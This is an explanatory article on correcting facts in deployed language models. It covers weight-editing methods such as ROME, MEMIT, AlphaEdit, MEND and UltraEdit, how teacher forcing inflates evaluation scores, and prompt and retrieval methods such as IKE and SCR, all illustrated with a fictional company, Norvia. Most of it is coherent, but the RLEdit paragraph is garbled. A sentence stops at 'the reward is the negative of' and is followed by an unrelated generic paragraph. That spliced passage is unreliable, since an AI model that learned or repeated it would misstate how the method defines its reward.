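# Correcting what a deployed AI model knows: rewriting its weights or intervening when the knowledge is used

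## What does it mean to correct a deployed model's knowledge?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the question and the tokens before it. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Correcting a deployed model's knowledge means changing its answer about some fact after the model has been trained and put into use. The answer may have been wrong from the start, or the world may have changed since.

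If a fictional company, Norvia, replaces its chief executive, Ada Lind, with Tom Berg, a model trained on text from before the change will still name Lind as chief executive. The right answer is simple and undisputed, but the system must be made to give it whenever it applies, without changing its other answers.

### How the model arrives at "Ada Lind"

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. Researchers have a rough account of how a model recalls a fact. Early layers combine the words of a name at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, then add stored attributes of the thing named to that token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wiring of these feed-forward layers to a switchboard. Finally, the model transfers the relevant attribute from that token to the last position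 of the prompt, just before the answer.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how much of the network a model needs to recall a fact like this. They gave two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, prompts like "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To find which layers the model could do without, they replaced the internal activity at chosen layers with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates. For most facts, the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one backup route through deeper layers. If the Norvia fact is typical, "Lind" isn't stored in any single place in the weights.

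A model can also answer from text in its prompt. If a press release about Berg's appointment comes before the question, the model can copy the name from it. The model then has two conflicting sources, its training and the prompt, and *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes the choice between recalling and copying as arbitration. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

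### What deployment fixes in place

A model's weights normally stay fixed after deployment. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model identifier refers to a single snapshot whose weights never change, and a new version gets a new identifier. The systems around the model, such as request routing and safety classifiers, can still change.

The snapshot is out of date on the day of release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists training data up to June 2026 and a release date of 1 September. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the same June cutoff for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, so a newer version may not have newer facts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Coverage also becomes thinner before the training data end. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on text through July 2025, but its knowledge is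 most reliable only through January of that year. If Norvia had changed its chief executive in August 2026, neither Fable model nor GPT-6 Astra could have learned about Berg in training.

Full retraining would eventually fix this, at great expense and on the developer's schedule, but it is poorly suited to changing a single fact. Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford working on early editing methods, explained why in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023). A teacher can tell a pupil that two plus two equals four, but training a model on the same statement produces a gradient, a list of proposed adjustments to each of its billions of weights. If the adjustments are too small, the model names Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister only in response to one exact wording, and if they are too large, it also names him as prime minister of India.

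Knowledge editing is the general term for methods that change a model's answer about a chosen fact without retraining it. These methods are fast. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) timed seven methods at 2.6 to 27.8 seconds per correction.

### Where the correction is written, and when it takes effect

Surveys usually sort these methods by whether they change the model's weights. *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that modify parameters from methods that leave them frozen and intervene when the model answers. Mitchell compares the first kind to a pupil whose beliefs a teacher has corrected, and the second to a pupil who carries a notebook of corrections.

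The division between rewriting weights and intervening when the knowledge is used combines two questions, where someone writes the correction and when it takes effect. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates such questions by describing any kind of model memory by its storage location, its persistence, how it is written and how it is accessed. For corrections, location and time of effect are enough to classify four options.

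| Option | Where the correction is | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changed base weights | In the model's own weights | On every input |
| Gated side memory | In added parameters or stored vectors; the original weights stay fixed | When a gate, the component that compares the question with the stored corrections, finds a match |
| Retrieved text | In a collection of documents outside the model | When a search finds the passage and adds it to the prompt |
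| Standing prompt text | In instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation | On every input |

Changing the base weights is a storage-time correction. Side memory and retrieved text are retrieval-time corrections because they are outside the original weights and take effect only when a question is relevant. Standing prompt text doesn't fit either category well, because it is outside the weights but the model processes it for every question. Side memory doesn't fit the usual division neatly either, since it may consist of trained parameters, like the base weights, but be inactive most of the time.

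Commercial products routinely use standing text in the prompt to correct what a model knows. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the instructions given to that model in the company's own chat apps. They include a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026, after Claude Opus 5's training data ended, and add that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". They also give a working eating-disorder helpline to replace one that no longer operates. For questions such as who holds an office, where no notice could cover every case, the instructions tell the model to give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and point to web search. Developers who run the same weights with a different prompt get none of these corrections.

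The two questions matter because each option can fail differently. Every computation uses the base weights, so changing them can alter answers about companies unrelated to Norvia. A gate can fail to open for a question about Norvia, or open for one about another company. A search can return the wrong document. Standing text needs no search or gate, but it takes up room in every prompt. With either standing or retrieved text, the model may still answer "Lind".

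Memory researchers ask a similar question about animals and humans. When experience contradicts something already learned, the brain might alter the old memory, or it might form a second memory that competes with the old one at recall. One proposed way of altering the original is reconsolidation, in which a recalled memory becomes unstable and has to stabilize again, possibly changed.

### Four measures of a correction

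An ideal correction changes every answer it should and no others. Salehoof and colleagues define this in terms of the original model f, the corrected model f* and the new answer y: f*(x) = y for any input x within the scope of the correction, and f*(x) = f(x) for any other input. Four measures show how close a method comes to this ideal.

Reliability is the share of corrected questions that get the new answer. For Norvia, the test question is the one used to make the correction, "Who is the chief executive of Norvia?" Real test questions are similar. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates the measure by asking who is president of Mexico. Generalization is the share of reworded versions, such as "Who runs Norvia these days?", that get the new answer.

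Locality is the degree to which answers to unrelated questions stay the same after an edit. For example, "In which city does Norvia have its headquarters?" should get the same answer as before. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) formally defines locality by comparison with the unedited model's own answer, so a wrong answer that stays wrong in the same way counts as a success. Many evaluators instead compare with a reference answer from a dataset, and a poor score on that measure can have very little to do with the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct on 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a widely used dataset. The model's answers agreed with the references on only about 33% of them. Even within that third, the model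 matched the exact reference wording only about 0.5% of the time, because it might write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name.

Portability measures how often the model correctly answers questions that depend on the corrected fact. For example, when asked where Norvia's chief executive went to university, the model should now name Berg's university. Ren and colleagues also count reversed questions, such as which company Tom Berg leads. A method can score well on reliability but poorly on portability. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that models edited with three prominent weight-editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, often answered the original question correctly but struggled to reason with the new fact. In experiments by Jung and colleagues, a Llama model corrected with AlphaEdit correctly answered about 60% of questions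 about the corrected facts, but only 8% of questions that required combining a corrected fact with others.

### Why teacher forcing inflates the scores

Many published scores depend on teacher forcing. The evaluator feeds the model the correct earlier words of the answer and checks only whether it predicts the next one. Formally, a model assigns a two-token answer the probability

p(y₁, y₂ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁),

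where x is the question. In ordinary use y₁ is whatever the model has just produced. Under teacher forcing it is the correct first token, even if the model would have chosen another.

Suppose the Norvia correction has failed and each name is one token. When the model generates the answer on its own, it writes "Ada Lind". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first word wrong, but the evaluator then supplies "Tom", and the model may well continue with "Berg". If it does, it scores 50%, although every user who asks will still get "Ada Lind". Liu and colleagues give a real example. Once "Massachusetts" is in place, "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question was. On the ZsRE questions where the unedited Llama model's own answer disagreed with the reference answer, it still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right under teacher forcing.

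*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections made one at a time, with six methods and three models, on questions from ordinary question-answering datasets. Average reliability was 95.6% under the field's usual test and 38.9% under realistic conditions. Teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words of the answer during the test, accounts for only part of that gap. With task instructions in the prompt, having Llama 3 8B continue from its own words instead lowered the reliability of ROME from 93.0% to 85.1%, and that of WISE, a side-memory method, from 83.8% to 59.2%.

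The length of the answer mattered more. The usual test cuts the output off where the correct answer would end. When Yang and colleagues let the model stop by itself, with another language model judging the answers, ROME's score fell from 78.3% to 55.6% and WISE's from 48.2% to 10.8%. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text, repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" or adding something false. Teacher forcing also hides this problem, because the supplied answer sets the length.

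*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that evaluators still use teacher forcing widely. No fixed adjustment converts a teacher-forced score into a realistic one. In Jung and colleagues' results, AlphaEdit's reliability fell from 91.2% under teacher forcing to 60.4% under realistic evaluation on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 98.6% to 20.1% on Qwen2.5 7B, while their own method lost about 11 points on the Llama model. *KLOD* (2026), which presents another weight-editing method, reports that after 3,000 corrections the method scored 99.6% on reliability in free generation and 48.0% on reworded questions. A near-perfect reliability score can therefore hold up in a realistic test, but evaluators have to run that test to find out whether it does.

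### One correction after another

The figures from Jung and colleagues and from *KLOD* come from sequential editing, which means applying corrections one after another to the same model, each on top of the last. Yang and colleagues' 38.9% comes from single edits, where the experimenter returns to the original model before each new correction. If θ₀ stands for the original weights, e₁, e₂ and so on for the corrections, and E for the editing method, then sequential editing is

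θₜ = E(θₜ₋₁, eₜ).

The method computes each change from weights that all the earlier changes have altered. Suppose an operator corrects Norvia first and then 999 other companies. The Norvia correction has to survive 999 later changes to the same network, and the method has to make the last correction on a model that 999 earlier ones have altered. To measure whether the Norvia fact lasts, an evaluator has to ask about it after the thousandth correction, because asking right after the first only measures whether the method can write the fact.

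The other options leave the base weights at θ₀, and successive corrections accumulate outside them. Ren and colleagues point out that methods with additional parameters keep updating those parameters, while methods with an external memory only add to the store. With each correction, the gate or search has more entries to select from.

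## How does rewriting the weights correct a fact?

An editing method writes the Norvia correction into a model's weights by adding a matrix of changes to one or more weight matrices. The most studied way of choosing those changes is locate-then-edit, which finds the layers where the model seems to recall the fact and then solves an equation for the change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Researchers now use ROME mainly as a baseline, but its successors still solve versions of its equation.

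### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Locate-then-edit begins with causal tracing, an experiment that runs the same prompt three times. In the first run, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the model's internal activity. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at a single layer and token, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

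Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward layers' contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Meng and colleagues therefore chose to edit a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network.

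### A feed-forward layer as a memory

A feed-forward layer contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the representation of the current token into a longer vector, k. The second, W, multiplies k to give the layer's output, Wk, which the model adds to the token's representation. ROME treats W as a memory in which the key, k, stands for the subject, here Norvia, and the value, Wk, carries the information the model retrieves about it. In Llama 2 7B, W has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns (Li and Chu, *AdaEdit*, 2025), so each key contains 11,008 numbers.

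ROME computes Norvia's key by running the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by the name, and averaging the vectors k at the name's last token. Averaging makes the correction depend less on the words before the name.

ROME finds the new value, v*, while keeping the model's weights fixed. It replaces the layer's output at "Norvia" with a trial vector, then adjusts that vector by gradient descent to make the answer "Tom Berg" more probable. A second term in the search penalizes changes in how the model continues "Norvia is a", so that the model still treats Norvia as a company. This term matters because the model reads from left to right, so it computes the key for "Norvia" before it reaches the words that distinguish "Norvia's chief executive is" from "Norvia's headquarters are in". Both prompts therefore get the new value, and v* has to encode the new chief executive without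 losing the headquarters.

ROME then computes the new matrix W′:

W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r = v* − Wk.

Here r is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer now gives, and the superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys that ordinary text produces, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. It measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys. Multiplying k by the inverse, C⁻¹, shrinks the parts of k along heavily used directions, so the change falls mostly on directions that other text seldom uses. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that W′k equals v* exactly. Of all the matrices that meet this condition, W′ changes the outputs for ordinary keys the least, by total squared error. The change is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix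 and gives the method its name.

### What the change does to other subjects

Multiplying W′ by the key q of some other subject shows the side effect:

W′q = Wq + r · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Every other subject receives the same vector r, the push toward "Tom Berg", scaled by how much its key overlaps with Norvia's. Suppose keys have only two entries, Norvia's key is k = (0.6, 0.8), and C is the identity matrix, so ordinary text uses both directions equally. C⁻¹ then drops out, and because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the scaling fraction is kᵀq, where q is the other subject's key. A company with key (1, 0) receives 60% of the change, and one with key (0, 1) receives 80%. Only a company with a key perpendicular to Norvia's, such as (0.8, −0.6), receives none.

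C redistributes this side effect but doesn't remove it. If ordinary text used the first direction more heavily, so that C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the share reaching (1, 0) would fall from 60% to about 21%, while the share reaching (0, 1) would rise from 80% to about 110%. The second share rises because the change must still produce the same result for Norvia while relying more on the second direction.

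### MEMIT: thousands of facts over several layers

ROME writes one fact into one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach with a method called MEMIT. Instead of fitting each new fact exactly, MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over the new facts and the old ones together. The solution for one layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

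where Δ is the matrix that MEMIT adds to W, K₁ has the keys of all the corrected subjects as its columns, and R has the corresponding gaps r. C₀ is the C of the ROME equation multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ protects the old associations better and fits the new ones less closely.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to be more robust. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, causal tracing was used to choose layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first computes what the representation of "Norvia" should be after layer 8. It then changes layer 3 to close about a sixth of the gap between the current representation and this target. It runs the model again to update the later layers' inputs, changes layer 4 to close a fifth of the remaining gap, and continues in this way until layer 8 closes the rest.

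After MEMIT wrote 10,000 corrections from the ZsRE dataset into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the corrected questions and 89.7% of the reworded ones. When ROME wrote the same facts one after another, those figures were 21.0% and 19.6%. The model's accuracy on unrelated questions was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME. These results are the main reason MEMIT replaced ROME for correcting more than a handful of facts.

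### AlphaEdit: keeping the change away from protected keys

MEMIT always balances new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead restricted the directions in which the matrix can change. They collected the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and broke K₀K₀ᵀ down into perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. Each comes with an eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly the protected keys use that direction. From the directions that the protected keys hardly use, they built a projection matrix P, which removes everything else from a key. If PK₀ = 0, then for any Δ

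(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the layer's output for every protected key stays exactly as it was.

In the two-dimensional example, protecting the company with key (1, 0) means that P sets the first entry of every key to zero. Norvia's key becomes (0, 0.8), so the editor has to multiply r by 1/0.8 = 1.25 to deliver all of r to Norvia through the second direction alone. The protected company receives none of the change, but the unprotected company with key (0, 1) receives 125% of it.

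| Key | ROME, both directions used equally | ROME, first direction used more (C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal) | Projection protecting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvia, (0.6, 0.8) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0) | 60% | 21% | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 80% | 110% | 125% |

As ordinary text uses the first direction more and more, ROME's shares approach the last column, so the projection is the limiting case of what C does. The share reaching (0, 1) also depends on how close Norvia's key is to the protected one. With k = (0.9, 0.44), it would be about 230%.

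If the editor protects (0, 1) as well, no free direction remains. P is then zero, so every permitted change is zero and the model still answers "Ada Lind". The same happens in any number of dimensions once the protected keys span the whole space. A hundred thousand keys with 11,008 entries each could easily span it, and Fang and colleagues note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so they count a direction as free if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01. This makes corrections possible, but the guarantee becomes approximate instead of exact.

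The full AlphaEdit equation has two more terms:

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier corrections, so the method discourages, but doesn't forbid, changes that would disturb them. The identity matrix I penalizes large changes, which makes the fit imperfect. With this penalty, only 39% of r would reach Norvia for the short key in the example, so the 125% assumes an exact fit without the penalty. For a key ten times as long, 98% would reach Norvia.

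Fang and colleagues made 2,000 corrections to Llama 3 8B, using deliberately false facts from the CounterFact dataset. The model then preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9% of cases when edited with AlphaEdit and 65.7% when edited with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model, however, because MEMIT reached 98.6% on GPT-J.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the Llama score almost exactly, at 99.3%. They also confirmed that editing lowers the model's score on questions about similar subjects, such as another city in place of the edited one, from 89.5% to 69.0%. The projection protects the sampled keys approximately and does not cover other subjects whose keys overlap with the corrected ones. The edited models also produced incoherent text even though their probability scores matched the original paper, and Suresh and Hariharan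 could not tell whether the released code or the editing itself was at fault.

Newer methods try to repair the approximation. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026), BetaEdit measures how much of each update leaks into protected directions, while EvoEdit recomputes the free directions as the model changes. The paper's own method is for several institutions that compute AlphaEdit updates separately and then combine them. An existing merging rule put up to 14% of the combined update, by size, back into protected directions, even though each institution's own update had avoided them almost perfectly.

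### Fine-tuning, and networks that learn to edit

The simplest alternative is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the corrected answer. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is also a column times a row, δuᵀ, where u is the vector entering the matrix and δ describes how the output should change to reduce the error. In the matrix that ROME edits, u is the key k. If the error were the squared distance between Wk and v*, one gradient step of the right size would give exactly the ROME update with C equal to the identity. Real fine-tuning usually changes many layers over many steps, using gradients from every token of the question, and has no C to limit the effect on other subjects.

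*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as overfitting, which persists even when the trainer limits how far the weights can move. Mixing the correction with the original training data protects other answers better, but the correction still doesn't carry over well to reworded questions, and the developer needs access to the training data. Fine-tuning isn't always the weakest method. In the MEMIT experiment with 10,000 facts, it reached 69.6% on the corrected questions, far ahead of ROME, probably because it optimized all the facts together, while ROME edited them one after another.

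Low-rank fine-tuning, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. For the Llama 2 matrix, a rank-8 product has about 121,000 trainable numbers instead of 45 million. The product can be added to W, which makes the correction a storage-time one, or kept separate as an adapter. The low rank saves memory but doesn't keep a correction local. ROME's update has the lowest possible rank and still affects every key that overlaps with Norvia's. MEMIT's updates are also low-rank, since their rank can't exceed the number of facts in the batch. Li and Chu found they could discard 80% of the entries in MEMIT's updates without hurting the corrections.

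Mitchell and colleagues tried to keep the speed of a single gradient step and remove its side effects. Their method, MEND, trains a small separate network to turn the raw gradient into a better change to the weights. A matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has a gradient of 100 million entries, too many for a small network to process. But the gradient for each token is the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, so the network takes only the 20,000 numbers in δ and u as input. It outputs modified versions of both vectors, whose product is the change to the matrix.

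During training, the network generates a separate change to the original model for each correction. It learns to make the edited model more likely to give the right answer to a reworded question while keeping the model's predictions for an unrelated question close to what they were. Training took less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. After that, each correction needs only one gradient and one pass through the small network.

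MEND learns to edit one particular set of weights, and every correction moves the model away from them. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that its edits get worse as the gap widens. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for such editors at around 100 corrections. In Fang and colleagues' test with 2,000 corrections to Llama 3 8B, MEND scored 0.9% on the corrected ZsRE questions. MALMEN, a successor, can write thousands of facts at once, but its editing network also learns from a fixed model.

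Li and colleagues' own method, RLEdit, trains the editing network on whole sequences of corrections. They describe this as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for a series of actions. The current weights and the next fact form the state, the proposed weight change is the action, and the reward is the negative of

One way to correct a fact is to adjust the model's weights to minimize the sum of three terms. The first is the error on the new fact and on unrelated questions, the second is the same errors for the last few corrections, and the third is a penalty on the size of the change.

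RLEdit adds up the rewards over a full sequence of corrections before updating the editing network, so the network is trained on the model at many stages of alteration. A change that damages recent corrections lowers the reward, though errors count less the older the correction is. Li and colleagues report that RLEdit still performed well after 20,000 corrections, at 0.17 seconds each.

### UltraEdit: the same ingredients without a trained editor

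*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computes the change directly, without an editing network. It uses the vector entering the layer, h, and the gradient at the layer's output, both read at the position of the answer. It doesn't require identifying which words in the question are the subject, whereas ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit must locate "Norvia" to find the key.

For each batch of corrections, UltraEdit joins h and the gradient into one long vector. It then subtracts a running average from each entry and divides by a running standard deviation, using statistics that it updates with every batch. The rescaled gradient, multiplied by a step size and by the squared length of the rescaled h, gives the desired change in the layer's output. Finally, the method solves for the weight change:

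Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV,

where the rows of H are the original vectors h and the rows of V are the desired output changes. (UltraEdit writes vectors as rows, so this Δ is the transpose of the earlier ones.) The solution resembles MEMIT's, with the identity matrix in place of C₀.

Gu and colleagues justify that replacement by arguing that the rescaling makes ordinary text use all directions about equally. The argument is incomplete because rescaling each entry separately equalizes their sizes but leaves the correlations between them, and because the equation uses the original h. The experimental evidence for rescaling is stronger. In a test with 20,000 corrections, removing it lowered the average score on corrected questions from 84.5% to 36.2%, and freezing the statistics instead of updating them lowered it to 1.1%.

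Ma, Chen and colleagues point out in *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) that MALMEN and RLEdit use the same running rescaling. When they removed it from each of the three methods, performance collapsed. They also found that the second half of a long sequence of corrections worked better after the first half than without it, because the earlier corrections had improved the statistics. Their own method, StableEdit, therefore runs some warm-up corrections first. It also removes the correlations between gradient entries.

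On Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraEdit scored 85.7% on corrected questions after 20,000 corrections and 83.5% after 2 million. Many other methods fail long before 2 million. Gu and colleagues tested the model's general abilities only up to 20,000 corrections and found they had barely changed, so the effect of 2 million corrections on those abilities is unknown.

### Does an editor need to know where the fact is?

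Ren and colleagues describe locate-then-edit as assuming that particular parameters hold a particular fact, while learned editors assume only that the pattern of a good change can be learned. ROME also relies on inferring where an editor should change a fact from where tracing finds it.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one separately, and used ROME to overwrite it at nine different layers. Tracing located many of the facts outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success,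 and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer may reflect failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the test with MEMIT and fine-tuning, and with other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came in an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as the tracing.

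They hypothesize that the layers all add to one running representation, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is consistent with the backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found. If it is right, ROME can make the model say "Tom Berg" while "Ada Lind" remains in other layers. The original ROME paper had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. The newer result is compatible with that conjecture, but it undermines the use of tracing to choose the layer.

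Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) also checked the pattern in a two-layer toy model, where tracing gave more weight to the first feed-forward layer. Such averages can justify a default layer for a whole model, even though the results for single facts don't help in choosing a layer. Hase and colleagues studied short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

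How a layer's output enters the rest of the network may matter more than where the fact is stored. Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit, unadapted, to five models that its inventors hadn't tested. It worked on Qwen2.5 3B and two small Llama models but failed on Gemma 2 2B, where only 0.4% of the corrected ZsRE answers were right. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the running representation. AlphaEdit assumes that the new value arrives unchanged, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the rescaling breaks this assumption. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that failure is harder to interpret because the unedited model already showed almost no preference for true answers over false ones.

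## How does text supplied at the moment of use correct a fact?

An operator can correct a fact in the prompt without assuming anything about which layer holds it or how that layer's output joins the rest of the network. In the simplest case, the operator puts one sentence, "The chief executive of Norvia is Tom Berg", before the user's question. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses this method under the name in-context editing (ICE).

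### Showing the model how far a correction reaches

In-context knowledge editing, or IKE, adds worked examples called demonstrations to show which questions a correction should affect, since a single sentence doesn't specify this. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three kinds. A "copy" demonstration restates a new fact, an "update" demonstration rewords the question before giving the new fact, and a "retain" demonstration gives a neighbouring fact that should stay the same. For Norvia, the demonstrations might come from an earlier correction about another company. The copy demonstration would name that company's new chief executive, the update demonstration would give the same name in reply to "Who runs the company?", and the retain demonstration would give the location of its headquarters,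 which haven't moved.

IKE picks demonstrations that resemble the current correction, using the cosine similarity between their vectors. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that IKE with Llama 2 7B scored 99.6% for reliability, 99.2% for generalization, 70.8% for portability and 64.1% for locality on ZsRE. Locality is low because the test also puts the correction and its demonstrations before the unrelated questions, and this text can change any answer that follows it, even though it changes no weights.

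More retain demonstrations should help with this, but *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many can push the model back to its outdated answer. The paper's method scores each candidate demonstration and includes only those above a learned threshold, so simple corrections get short prompts.

### Finding the right correction among thousands

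IKE assumes that someone has already matched the correction to the question. An operator with thousands of corrections needs a search, and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) provides one. A separate model, the retriever, turns every stored passage f and the incoming question q into vectors E(f) and E(q). It scores each passage by the product

E(q)ᵀE(f),

and the system adds the k highest-scoring passages to the prompt. To correct a fact, the operator adds a passage to the store.

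The search returns its k best matches even when the store holds nothing relevant, and irrelevant text can do harm. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an earlier study of six models in which, in over 60% of cases, an unrelated passage kept the models from using an answer stored in their weights. Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a method proposed in *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025), therefore checks whether any retrieved statement applies before using one.

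Suppose the store contains "The chief executive of Norvia is Tom Berg" and a user asks, "Who runs Norvia these days?" SCR fetches the statements most similar to the question, which might include this one and a few about the heads of other companies. It then prompts the model with the question and these candidates to return the best match, or "no relevant fact" if none can answer the question. The model returns the Norvia statement. SCR calls the model again with only that statement and the question, and the model answers "Tom Berg".

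If the user asks where Norvia has its headquarters, the search will probably return the same statement, because the question also mentions Norvia. This time the model should reply "no relevant fact". SCR then sends the question by itself, and the model answers from its weights as it did before the correction. He and colleagues found that questions about other attributes of a corrected subject were often very similar to the stored statements, so a similarity threshold alone could not separate them from questions that needed the correction. SCR instead has the language model itself decide whether a statement is relevant, which requires an extra call for every question.

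The wording of the selection step could cause errors on questions that depend on a correction indirectly. "The chief executive of Norvia is Tom Berg" doesn't include where Berg went to university, so a model that follows the instruction literally will reject the statement when asked where Norvia's chief executive studied, and will then name Lind's university. SCR had the best average score of the eleven methods that He and colleagues compared, but it was weak on this kind of question. With Llama 3.1 8B on one of their two datasets, it answered 92.4% of the corrected questions but only 35.3% of the questions that depended on them.

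### When the search misses the right passage

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, measured how much correcting a fact this way depends on the search. They invented 1,000 changes to real companies, people, landmarks and other subjects, used GPT-4o to write five news articles about each change, and mixed these with about 48,000 real articles. For each question, the retriever fetched five 256-token passages.

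On multiple-choice questions about the changes, Llama 3.1 8B chose the new fact over the old one 82% of the time, and Mistral 7B 75%. Retrieval was easy for these questions because the answer options repeated wording from the articles. Li and Goyal also wrote 60 questions that never name the changed subject. For example, if an article reports that H&M has left Russia, the model should not suggest H&M when a user asks where to shop in Moscow. With the retrieved passages in the prompt, 16.8% of answers reflected the new fact and 66.2% the old one. When Li and Goyal supplied the right passages themselves, 69.6% reflected the new fact and 25.5% the old one.

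Most of the failures therefore came from the search, although about a quarter of the answers still reflected the old fact even when the prompt included the correction. A request for "chief executives who could speak at our shipping conference" contains nothing that would lead the retriever to Norvia, so the model may well suggest Ada Lind.

### When the passage is out of date

A search can also find an old passage along with the new one. After the change at Norvia, the collection contains the press release about Berg and many older articles that name Lind, and all of them match the question. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, found that retrievers good at finding relevant passages also returned outdated ones more than half the time. Outdated passages damaged the answers far more than passages that were merely distracting.

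In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end judicial deference to federal agencies. They took the questions a model answered correctly without help, added one document supporting the outdated answer, and counted how often the model then answered incorrectly.

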